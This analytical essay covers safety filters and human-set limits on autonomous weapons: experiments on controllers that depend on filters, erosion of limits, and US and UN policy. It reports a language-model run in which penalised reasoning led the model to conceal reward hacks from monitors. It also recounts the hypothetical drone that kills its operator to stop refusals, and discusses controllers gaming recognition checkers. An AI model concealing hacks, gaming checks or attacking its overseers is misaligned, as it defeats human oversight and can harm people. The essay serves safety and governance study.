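Hamilton and colleagues left the size of the penalty for later work. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested it on a simulated small quadrotor, which had to fly a figure eight in five seconds while staying within limits on position, speed and tilt. The quadrotor trained with a filter, and its reward fell in proportion to the square of each correction. The highest possible score was 250.

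| Penalty weight | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| 1 | 214 | 31 |
| 10 | 211 | 211 |
| 100 | 202 | 202 |

Each figure is an average over five training runs. At the two lower weights, the drone could barely follow the path once the researchers removed the filter. At a weight of 10, removing the filter didn't change the average, although results without it varied widely.

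Every version broke the limits at least some of the time without the filter, and none did with it. A larger penalty made violations rarer, so it could restore the drone's performance, but it couldn't guarantee that the drone would stay within the limits.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, separated the effects of the filter and the penalty. Their simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls, and they tested each controller on 1,000 random layouts:

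| Training method | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not reported | 51.4% |

Without a filter at run time, the controller trained with one did worse than the controller trained with neither safeguard. This is probably because the ordinary reward already deducted a point for each collision, and the robot hardly ever crashed with the filter on, so the controller had little chance to learn from that penalty.

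The penalty accounts for most of the safe behaviour that remained after the filter was removed, since adding the filter during training raised success by less than one percentage point. The gain rose to about four points when the researchers added random disturbances. Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot with both, and it avoided obstacles and climbed 30-centimetre steps without a run-time filter.

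Omitting the filter is reasonable for a robot with limited computing power and noisy sensors. It would be a poor tradeoff for a weapon, because omitting the filter in the navigation test raised failures from 10 to 73 per 1,000.

A strong enough reward for something else can also outweigh a penalty. In *Learning When to Act*, a study with authors from the US Naval Academy and the Naval Research Laboratory, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained controllers to decide how long to wait before sending the next command. Longer waits earned more reward, and each override by the RTA layer cost 100 points. When waiting was given a high weight, one algorithm lengthened its waits beyond what was safe and ended up under sustained overrides, so the researchers kept versions saved before this happened. Another algorithm triggered no overrides at any weight, so the outcome depended on the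 learning algorithm as well as the reward.

The same study shows why a low override rate in testing may be misleading. In a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the safety filter overrode the best controller on about 0.04% of steps. When Haroon and colleagues cut the mass by 30% without retraining the controller, the rate rose to almost 14%. Every run still ended safely, because the filter made up for what the controller hadn't learned. Training on a range of masses removed the problem. An armed drone that seldom needs its filter on a test range may still need it often in a war, where the wind, the damage and the enemy are unfamiliar.

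### Training to work with the filter

Much of the 2026 research examines how well a controller can perform on the assumption that the filter will stay on. Oh and colleagues used their perfect-filter theorem to recommend training and deploying the controller with the same filter, and choosing the most permissive one available.

In September 2026 Wu and colleagues applied this method to a contest. Two four-legged robots on a 5.2 by 3 metre field each try to reach the other's line first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained a filter against a simulated adversary that tried to make the robot fail, then trained controllers to play each other behind the filter, with no reward for avoiding overrides.

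These controllers won 76.5% of their simulated games against all opponents, while the best of eight alternatives won 56%. They were also harder to exploit. Their toughest opponent won 11 percentage points more of its games against them than it lost, while the toughest opponents of the alternatives had margins of 54 to 75 points.

Four of the alternatives were trained without a filter and received one only for the matches. Adding the filter raised the share of their games without a violation by up to 22.4 percentage points, but changed their win rates by no more than 7.4 points. In a version with one attacker and one defender, three of the four won less often with the filter than without it, and the best of them fell from 68% to 46%. Wu and colleagues explain that these controllers had not learned to "cooperate with the filter", so in some states they repeatedly proposed actions that it had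 to correct.

A real robot then played a person, ten times in each role. It scored in seven attacks and defended successfully in seven games, while the best alternatives succeeded in five attacks and six defences. Ten games per role are too few to establish such small differences, but the games were a useful check on the simulations because the person's tactics were new to the robot.

*FAITH*, from October 2026, reports similar benefits for a humanoid with 29 joints that had to keep out of zones representing people. In 4,096 simulated walks, the robot stayed out of the zones 99.95% of the time, compared with 80.4% for a controller with no filter, and kept 97% of the unfiltered controller's score. When the robot was pushed at the start, the figures were 85% and 22%. After a hard push, it gave up its balance and fell away from the protected zone.

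When the controller in the study didn't train through the filter, its score on a simulated car task fell from 19.2 to 9.0 and its safety rate fell from 100% to 98.4%. The tests on a physical humanoid were demonstrations without safety statistics.

The contest and the humanoid study are good evidence that a controller performs better when it has trained with its filter. Neither tested its finished controllers with the filter off, so they don't show whether a controller can work without one. Both also trained controllers behind a filter without penalizing overrides, the same method used before the drop from 0.92 to 0.34 in 2D docking and from 98.8% to 38.7% in the navigation task. Wu and colleagues noticed that feints and sudden turns appeared early in training, and attribute this to the filter steadying the robot whenever it approached danger. Some of those moves may work only with the filter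 on.

### If the filter never comes off

People who build filtered controllers can reply that a controller should be judged with its filter, as a car is judged with its brakes. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues write that a controller's dependence on its filter isn't a problem if the filter is in use whenever the controller is. This is reasonable if the filter is reliable, and a weapon should be able to fire only when its filter is working.

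The results of Yang and colleagues give a rough idea of how reliable it has to be. Suppose the filter is missing from a given share of runs, and the controllers fail at the rates in the navigation test:

| Share of runs without the filter | Failures, trained with filter only | Failures, trained with filter and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 7.2% | 1.6% |
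| 100% | 61.3% | 7.3% |

Dependence on the filter does little harm if the filter is missing from one run in a hundred, but if it is missing from one in ten, the controller that depends on it fails more than four times as often as the one that doesn't.

If a filter is imperfect, a controller's dependence on it matters even if the filter is never removed. In the 2D docking tests where a penalty cut interventions from 242 per attempt to about one, a filter that missed one in a hundred needed interventions would miss two or three per attempt with the dependent controllers, but only about one every 90 attempts with the controllers trained under the penalty. These figures are only rough, because real misses would cluster. They still give the enclosed-search view some support, because a dependent controller sends the filter far more forbidden proposals.

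Combat could disable a filter, for example if shrapnel destroyed its processor. Even if losing the filter disarmed the drone, the drone would still have to fly home with a controller that may have learned to rely on the filter to avoid hitting the ground.

Jamming or spoofing may instead leave the filter with a false position, so that it approves a strike beside the clinic. A controller that had learned to avoid clinics would help only if it could recognize the clinic another way, such as from its camera image.

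People can also remove or loosen a filter. Suppose two patrol drones have trained with a filter that blocks strikes on targets within 300 metres of a clinic. One has learned to wait until its target, a pickup truck, is far enough away, while the other keeps proposing the strike and being refused. If a commander cuts the limit to 250 metres and the truck is already beyond that, the second drone fires at once, but the first may keep waiting until someone retrains it. The drones behaved identically under the old limit, so only a record of refused proposals would have revealed the difference.

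A penalty for overrides would discourage the second drone's habit. But if a limit depends on recognition software, the penalty would also reward the drone for finding camera angles that get a strike approved.

### A penalty on written reasoning

In a recent example from language models, a penalty changed what a monitor could detect more than it changed the models' behaviour. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that score well without doing the task properly.

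Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected the written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

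If those signs track the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled while openly discussed ones fell by about a tenth. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer affected the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the model to leave more hacks unmentioned. Cheng also reports that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what their written reasoning contains.

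The parallel with weapons is limited. The experiment was one small run, and the model produced text instead of flying an aircraft. An RTA layer also acts on measured speed or position, which a controller can't change by describing them differently. But the result is relevant to checkers that judge evidence the controller can influence, such as a camera view it chooses or a written case for a strike. It is a reason to measure the behaviour separately from whatever the penalty acts on.

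### The drone that never attacked its operator

The best-known story about a weapon attacking its own safeguard describes events that never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton (not the Hamilton of the docking study), then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone. It earned points for destroying missile sites but needed a human operator's approval. Because refusals meant fewer points, the drone killed the operator. After its trainers penalized killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower used to send refusals.

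The society published a summary of the talk, and news outlets around the world reported the scenario as a real simulation. The Air Force denied having run one. Colonel Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and that the scenario was a thought experiment from outside the military. He still considered the outcome plausible.

The scenario is reasonable as a thought experiment. The operator's refusals reduce the score, so anything that prevents refusals raises it, and penalizing one way of preventing them leaves the others open. But the scenario didn't come from a training run, so there is no reward function to inspect and no rate at which the behaviour occurred. A real controller could learn to attack the operator only if the simulator allowed weapons to hit the operator, the controller tried this during training, and its algorithm connected the missing refusals with the extra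 points. Langlois and Everitt found that some algorithms don't make that connection.

The failures in the docking and navigation experiments were much more ordinary. Controllers flew too fast or hit obstacles when nothing stopped them. No controller tampered with its filter, but the experiments gave them no way to do so.

### No weapon in the experiments

None of these training experiments involved a weapon or a decision to fire. Their filters enforced limits on angle, speed, position and distance, which are the kind machines check best. No filter enforced a rule about what an object is or how much civilian harm is acceptable. The experiments therefore don't show whether a controller trained behind a recognition-based checker would learn to avoid civilians, or only to avoid views in which the software recognizes them.

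Researchers could test this in simulation. They could train the patrol drone's controller with ten or more random seeds, with and without a penalty for refused strikes, and record every proposal. They could then switch the checker off, cut the protected radius to 250 metres, or replace the recognition software with a version that makes different mistakes. Because the simulation specifies each target's true identity, they could count unlawful proposals as well as unlawful strikes. If the controller had learned only how to get strikes past the old software, the new version would refuse many strikes that the old one had approved.

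## Who can loosen the constraints

People can still loosen a checker that no controller can bypass, and those best placed to do so are often the ones who want results from the weapon. The protected radius, the recognition threshold and the rules of engagement are all human choices, as is whether the checker is on. Owners of DJI drones turned a no-fly barrier into a warning by installing an update, and F-16 pilots trust their collision avoidance system partly because they can switch it off.

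### The steam-engine owner and the commander

Andreas Matthias, the philosopher whose argument about learning machines Arkin's group had tried to answer, later criticized the ethical governor itself. *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (Matthias, 2011) argues that the comparison with Watt's governor obscures a conflict of interest. The owner of a steam engine wants the governor to work because a runaway engine wrecks the owner's machinery. But the designer or operator of a military robot may lose a target, a truck or a soldier on their own side each time the governor blocks a strike, while the harm from a wrongful strike falls mainly on strangers. A weaker governor may therefore suit the people who build and maintain it. Matthias concludes that this conflict makes effective control impossible with the design Arkin proposed.

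Operators of autonomous weapons can have a motive to loosen the constraints, but that doesn't make the constraints impossible to maintain. Steamboat crews faced a similar temptation and sometimes held the safety valve shut to get more speed. Lorry drivers who earn more by driving faster have a motive to tamper with their speed limiters. Regulators respond with seals and inspections, and most limiters keep working.

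A military operator is also made up of people with different interests. A convoy commander who lost two trucks this week would like the protected radius cut to 250 metres. Headquarters may prefer 300 because it needs the town's cooperation for the next year. A government has to consider allies, courts and voters. Matthias's argument is strongest against letting the convoy commander control the settings, and weaker if someone else in the army controls them.

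### Laws, orders and morals

Matthias also objects that the governor confuses laws, rules of just war, rules of engagement and moral rules. For anyone worried about loosening, the important difference is who can change them:

| Kind of rule | Who can change it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of war | States, by treaty or long practice | Years or decades |
| Rules of engagement | Commanders and governments | Days, sometimes hours |
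| Moral rules | Nobody, by giving an order | Not applicable |

Arkin's prototype keeps laws and rules of engagement in separate databases, and only changes to the legal prohibitions need two people's permission, so the criticism that it confuses the two is partly unfair. But the separation fails for proportionality, a legal standard that the prototype handles as a mission setting. If a planner raises a target's priority from 2 to 5, the governor permits high collateral damage instead of low, even though the planner hasn't edited a law or overridden a refusal.

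The charge is harder to answer for moral rules. Matthias writes that the governor metaphor treats ethics as correcting deviations from a reference action, and so overlooks conscience and dissent. A soldier ordered to shell a clinic can refuse, but a governor blocks only what its rules forbid, and if someone loosens those rules, it applies the looser ones. Arkin would probably reply that conscience is unreliable, and the survey of soldiers back from Iraq gives that some support. Still, an army that replaces soldiers with governed machines loses a check that has occasionally stopped unlawful orders.

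### Two keys in one chain of command

Arkin's design has three possible answers to the clash of interests: two-person authorization, reports of every override, and the responsibility of named people.

A two-key rule, which requires two people to approve a request to loosen the constraints, works well only if they would make different mistakes. Suppose each person, deciding alone, would approve 10 of every 100 improper requests. If their judgments are independent, about 1 request in 100 gets both approvals. But Arkin and colleagues suggest the operator and an immediate superior, who share a mission and probably see it the same way. If the superior agrees to 8 of the 10 requests the operator approved, 8 in 100 get through. An officer outside the mission, such as a lawyer who answers to a different headquarters, would be a better second approver.

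The reporting rule is a strong check on overrides, since the report goes to military lawyers and international authorities as well as to the operator's superiors. It is a weaker check on changes to settings. A commander who lowers the recognition threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 before launch doesn't have to override anything afterwards, and the strikes will appear in the log as properly approved. To expose the change, the log has to store every setting in force at each strike, its previous value, and who changed it.

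Command responsibility gives officers a personal reason to keep the checker strict, which is the interest that Matthias finds missing. In international criminal law, a commander can be guilty of subordinates' crimes if the commander knew or should have known about them and did nothing. But the doctrine fits machines badly, because a drone can't commit a crime. Tan describes a brigade that launches a swarm against a particular tank formation 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance detected it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the swarm then searches for individual tanks and attacks one unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

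Responsibility for loosening a limit is simpler. An officer who lowers a threshold has done something personally, and a good log can prove it.

Matthias also warns that experiments of this kind could lead to ad hoc regulation of battlefield ethics, beyond public scrutiny and democratic control. A settings file is more obscure than a treaty, but most armies already keep their rules of engagement secret. An investigator could also read an explicit rule in a database more easily than reconstruct what a captain said over the radio. The log could therefore make scrutiny easier, provided someone outside the unit can see it.

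### One changed sign

In three experiments, Vanderelst and Winfield altered an ethical robot, designed to help a human, so that it behaved competitively or even aggressively. They found the change remarkably easy, because a robot that can protect people must be able to predict what will harm them, and a robot designed to harm them or disregard their safety can use the same predictions.

An invented robot shows how this can happen. It moves around near a hole in the ground and a person, and it scores three possible actions for danger:

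| Action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Continue to its own goal | 0 | 4 |
| Stand between the person and the hole | 3 | 0 |
| Drive at the person | 3 | 10 |

The robot picks the action with the lowest value of

danger to robot + *w* × danger to person.

With *w* = 1, the three values are 4, 3 and 13, and the robot stands guard. With *w* = 0, they are 0, 3 and 3, and it carries on with its own task. With *w* = −1, they are −4, 3 and −7, and it drives at the person. The sensors, predictions and nearly all the code are the same in each case.

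Vanderelst and Winfield still favour building ethical robots, but conclude that engineering can't prevent misuse and that legislation has to. But a government that wants to kill civilians can do so with weapons it already has, so an inverted governor would add little. The danger is greater when a weapon changes hands. The ICRC warns that armed groups and states may acquire, modify or misuse autonomous weapons that target people, and that police or criminals may use them outside wars. If a captured drone stored a list of every clinic and school in the district, its new owners could use the list to choose targets.

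Designers can make tampering harder by having the checker accept only settings that carry a valid digital signature. This stops a thief without the signing key from loading looser settings, but anyone who legitimately holds the key can still load them.

### Too much refusal

Some critics think the governor is already too strict. Arkin describes it as a bottleneck, and Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, asks why anyone would want one in a weapon that must observe, decide and act faster than its enemy. War presents more situations than any program can anticipate, so the governor may become a "functionality choke" that blocks many lawful attacks and leaves the weapon useless to an army. Musandu also complains that the governor doesn't learn, so every correction has to wait for a person.

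The objection about speed is the weaker half of this complaint, because testing a few logical rules takes very little time. Even the care-robot enforcer added only 76 milliseconds. The longer delays come from flying round for a better view or waiting for an operator.

The complaint about blocked attacks is more serious, but Musandu wrongly attributes the problem to a shortage of constraints. Arkin's governor blocks attacks when it lacks an *obligation* to carry them out, whereas a missing prohibition makes it more permissive. A commander could fix the problem by adding an obligation to "engage all hostile vehicles", but that would remove most of the control.

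Musandu's alternative is a set of switches that a target's characteristics turn on or off. One switch permits pre-programmed attacks, another forbids attacks that break the law or the rules of engagement, and a third prompts a human operator to carry out the attack when no rule forbids the target. If two switches apply at once, the weapon does nothing and waits for new data. The third switch is a sensible middle course because it lets someone deal with an unforeseen threat without permanently changing the rules, but it needs a working radio link and an operator with time to think.

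Other switches give the machine much more freedom. One lets it attack whoever has shown hostile action, along with their "supporting structures", so loosening a governor that seems too strict can quickly lead to attacks on buildings. Another lets it learn from observation that a target is hostile. Musandu proposes this design but reports no tests of it.

### An enemy that fires at once

The pressure to loosen a limit depends partly on what the other side does. Suppose two drones from opposing sides detect each other at the same moment, and each can fire once. The first to fire has an 80% chance of destroying the other. If it misses, the other fires back with the same chance of a hit. The drone that fires first is destroyed 16% of the time (0.2 × 0.8), and the other is destroyed 80% of the time.

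Now suppose that one army's checker makes its drones take a second look before firing. If the enemy's drones do the same, or if neither side's do, each drone is equally likely to fire first and is lost 48% of the time. The table gives the number of drones the first army must send for each one that survives:

| | Enemy takes a second look | Enemy fires at once |
|---|---|---|
| Own drone takes a second look | 1.9 | 5.0 |
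| Own drone fires at once | 1.2 | 1.9 |

The second look adds about 0.7 drones per survivor against a careful enemy and 3.1 against one that fires at once. An enemy that fires at once therefore raises the limit's shadow price without changing the limit itself. The two armies face a prisoner's dilemma. If both drop the second look, both return to 1.9 drones per survivor, so neither gains anything militarily, and both attack the wrong things more often.

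An enemy can also exploit a limit so that obeying it does more harm to the mission. In the convoy example, one gun near a clinic cuts the convoy's chance of getting through from 0.95 to 0.80. If the enemy puts three guns near three protected sites, and each has the same proportional effect, the chance falls to about 0.57. Permission to strike near protected sites would then raise the chance by 0.38 instead of 0.15.

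This argument has limits. The second look matters in a duel because it takes time, but a rule against firing near clinics doesn't slow a drone down. An enemy's violations also don't release an army from its legal duty to spare civilians. An army may lawfully give up only the part of a setting that goes beyond what the law requires, which may include much of a 300-metre radius.

An army could also loosen the constraints selectively. Two drones fighting over open water endanger hardly anyone else, so dropping the second look there adds little risk. The checker would need a geofence marking where the quicker rule applies, and it can enforce that kind of limit well.

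Agreements to keep such checks are hard to verify. Musandu points out that outsiders can determine whether a weapon follows the law only by capturing it, taking it apart, decompiling its code and testing it. Each army therefore has to guess what the other's software does, and a cautious general will assume that it fires at once. Inspectors can count missiles, but such a check is a few lines of code, which an army could restore for the inspection and delete the next day.

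### What the American directive requires

In the United States, the main rules on loosening a weapon's limits come from Directive 3000.09. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Nobody has formally defined "appropriate". According to Tan, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon and its surroundings. That flexibility is reasonable, but it also allows officials to accept less human judgment without changing the directive's text.

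The directive's limits on time and area must match the intentions of commanders and operators, so they are only as strict as those intentions. Developers must test each system in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts, and show that it is robust enough to keep failures rare. If they later change the software, they must retest it to check that the change hasn't weakened critical safety features.

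Three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must also approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review, except for its legal part, in cases of urgent military need.

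The most important provision on loosening constraints requires a new review for a modified version of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures have changed substantially. This would probably apply to a decision to send the patrol drone after people instead of vehicles, but it might well not apply to a cut in the protected radius from 300 metres to 250.

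Some American-made weapons are semi-autonomous only because of how people use them. Tan's example is the Altius, a drone from the defence company Anduril. The company presents it as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator only watches, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. A change of procedure could remove that decision without any change to the hardware. The directive's review would then apply, so the protection against this kind of loosening is institutional rather than technical.

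The directive was due for revision by 3 September 2026, and by early December there was still no widely reported replacement.

### Who may hold the off switch

That deadline came from the White House memorandum of 5 June 2026, which also requires a review of the directive every year. Officials could use each review to tighten rules that have proved weak or to relax rules that commanders dislike. The memorandum generally aims to speed adoption, and it tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also calls for a classified annex, so the public may never see some of what follows from it.

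The memorandum makes a larger change to who can block a system. Four months earlier, as Tan mentions, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic had fallen out over several issues, including the use of Anthropic's model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic wanted its contract to prohibit that use, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose. The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They may grant exceptions of up to a year, but must report each one in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

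Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) describes this policy as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The official wording is a little narrower. A remote switch that lets a supplier shut down a drone is plainly a capability to prevent its use, but a contract clause that forbids a use leaves the drone working, and the supplier would have to go to court to enforce it. Still, a company that insisted on such clauses would fit badly with the policy, and few are likely to test whether the wording allows them.

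The government has a good case against the remote switch. A commander can't rely on a weapon that a supplier might turn off in the middle of a battle, and nobody elected the supplier. The same passage bars suppliers from materially changing a system without the government's knowledge and approval, so a company could not quietly relax a checker in a routine update, as DJI did with its fence. Against this, a supplier that can refuse is one of the few parties outside the chain of command with any hold over the limits. Matthias's clash of interests gets worse when everyone who can refuse also wants the mission to succeed. (A supplier has a conflict too, since it wants the next contract.)

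The memorandum does require AI systems to be controllable and to operate lawfully. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and steerability as the ability to shape its behaviour towards a given set of objectives. Both properties help whoever is in charge get the behaviour they want, but they don't limit which objectives that person may choose, so the limits have to come from the law and the officials who apply it. The privacy group EPIC doubts that this is enough, and its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the order "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

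### A Senate draft and a new command

A president or defence secretary can rewrite a directive, but not a statute. In its draft of the 2027 defence bill, finished on 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed turning part of Directive 3000.09 into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the main provisions would write the existing review process into law and require that weapons let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control. Each system would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

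The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and recommends a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. Its only categorical ban in this area is on using AI or autonomy to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Records of targeting logic would help an investigator find out whether someone had loosened a limit, as long as the records include the settings as well as the decision. The repository could be even more useful, because near misses are far more common than disasters and would show sooner that a new setting was too loose. The Pentagon's independent office for operational testing would check that these weapons work against adaptive enemies. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's budget request for the year cut that office's funding by two-thirds. With a third of the money, the office can examine fewer changes, regardless of what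 the statute requires.

The provisions were still undecided in the autumn. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include strong limits in the bill.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been building institutions meant to move faster. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command, which is supposed to fix an acquisition system that can't keep pace with technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). A memo two months later set near-term deadlines for establishing the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). In November, Hegseth also issued guidance meant to shorten the approval process for weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026,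 *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

Buying weapons faster doesn't by itself loosen any of the limits built into them. Haste is also reasonable for counter-drone weapons, since their targets are machines and delay can kill the people they defend. But a command created to field autonomous weapons quickly would be a poor choice to control the checkers' settings, for the reason Matthias gave about operators.

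### Two more years in Geneva

A treaty could set limits that no single government can relax on its own. The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons came fairly close to a treaty text. According to a UN transcript, its chair told delegates that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

According to the ICRC, the July draft of that report would prohibit weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. It would also require human judgement and control, and testing in realistic and varied environments. The ICRC considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, even though it lacked the ban the ICRC wants on weapons that target people.

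In November, Brazil and six other countries proposed starting work on a binding rulebook, but the conference decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block an agreement. The conference instead extended discussions for two years without committing to binding rules. Brazil's ambassador said technology is moving faster than diplomacy, and ABC News reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States for the weaker outcome.

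The consensus rule makes international limits hard to create and would make them hard to relax formally once agreed. States can still leave a treaty, however, and can reinterpret one even more easily. The 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS would bar weapons from changing their own mission parameters, but a commander could still change those parameters daily.

### Widening authority and wearing it away

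A limit can be loosened responsibly. Suppose the enemy starts mounting guns on pickups in a valley that all civilians have left. A headquarters takes legal advice, permits its drone to strike armed pickups there for ten days, and has engineers test the new rule before anyone uses it. The old rule then returns. The drone has wider authority during those ten days, but a competent person decided on the whole change, knew the reasons for it and can answer for it.

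Erosion can consist entirely of steps that look just as reasonable. Suppose a commander asks for a 10% cut in the protected radius because of one awkward gun, gets it, and asks again the next month. Each request compares the new radius with the current one:

| Cuts of 10% | Radius | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 m | 0% |
| 1 | 270 m | 10% |
| 2 | 243 m | 19% |
| 4 | 197 m | 34% |
| 7 | 143 m | 52% |

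After seven cuts the radius is 143 metres, less than half its original size, and no one has decided that this distance is safe. Waivers can have the same effect. One urgent waiver of senior review in a year is an exception, but if every new drone gets one, no new drone goes through senior review.

Separate custody is the best protection against a commander under pressure. An office outside the mission holds the signing key for the checker's settings, so a convoy commander who wants looser limits after losing trucks has to persuade someone who isn't under the same pressure. For lawful requests to widen the limits, the same office confirms that the person asking has the authority to do so. Separate custody gives little protection against gradual loosening if the office sees only one small request at a time, and none if the government as a whole wants looser limits.

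Re-review after changes deals with erosion better if reviewers compare each new setting with the last one they fully tested. A rule that any total change above 15% requires a new review would stop the commander at the second cut. Automatic expiry helps too, because the commander then has to justify 270 metres again before asking for 243. For lawful widening, re-review instead checks whether the new rule works as intended, for instance whether the recognition software can tell an armed pickup from one carrying pipes.

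Public reporting is the only one of these safeguards that works when the whole chain of command has the same motive. An army could publish how many waivers it granted, how often officers loosened a setting and how often they overrode a refusal. It could keep the radius itself secret, since publishing it would tell the enemy where to place its guns. A legislature that saw waivers rise from 2 to 40 in a year would notice an erosion that it couldn't see in any single file. The June memorandum requires a fixed term and a written report for exceptions to its contracting policy, and the same rule would be a good start for weapons settings. Those reports currently go to two White House advisers, who work for the president who wants faster adoption.
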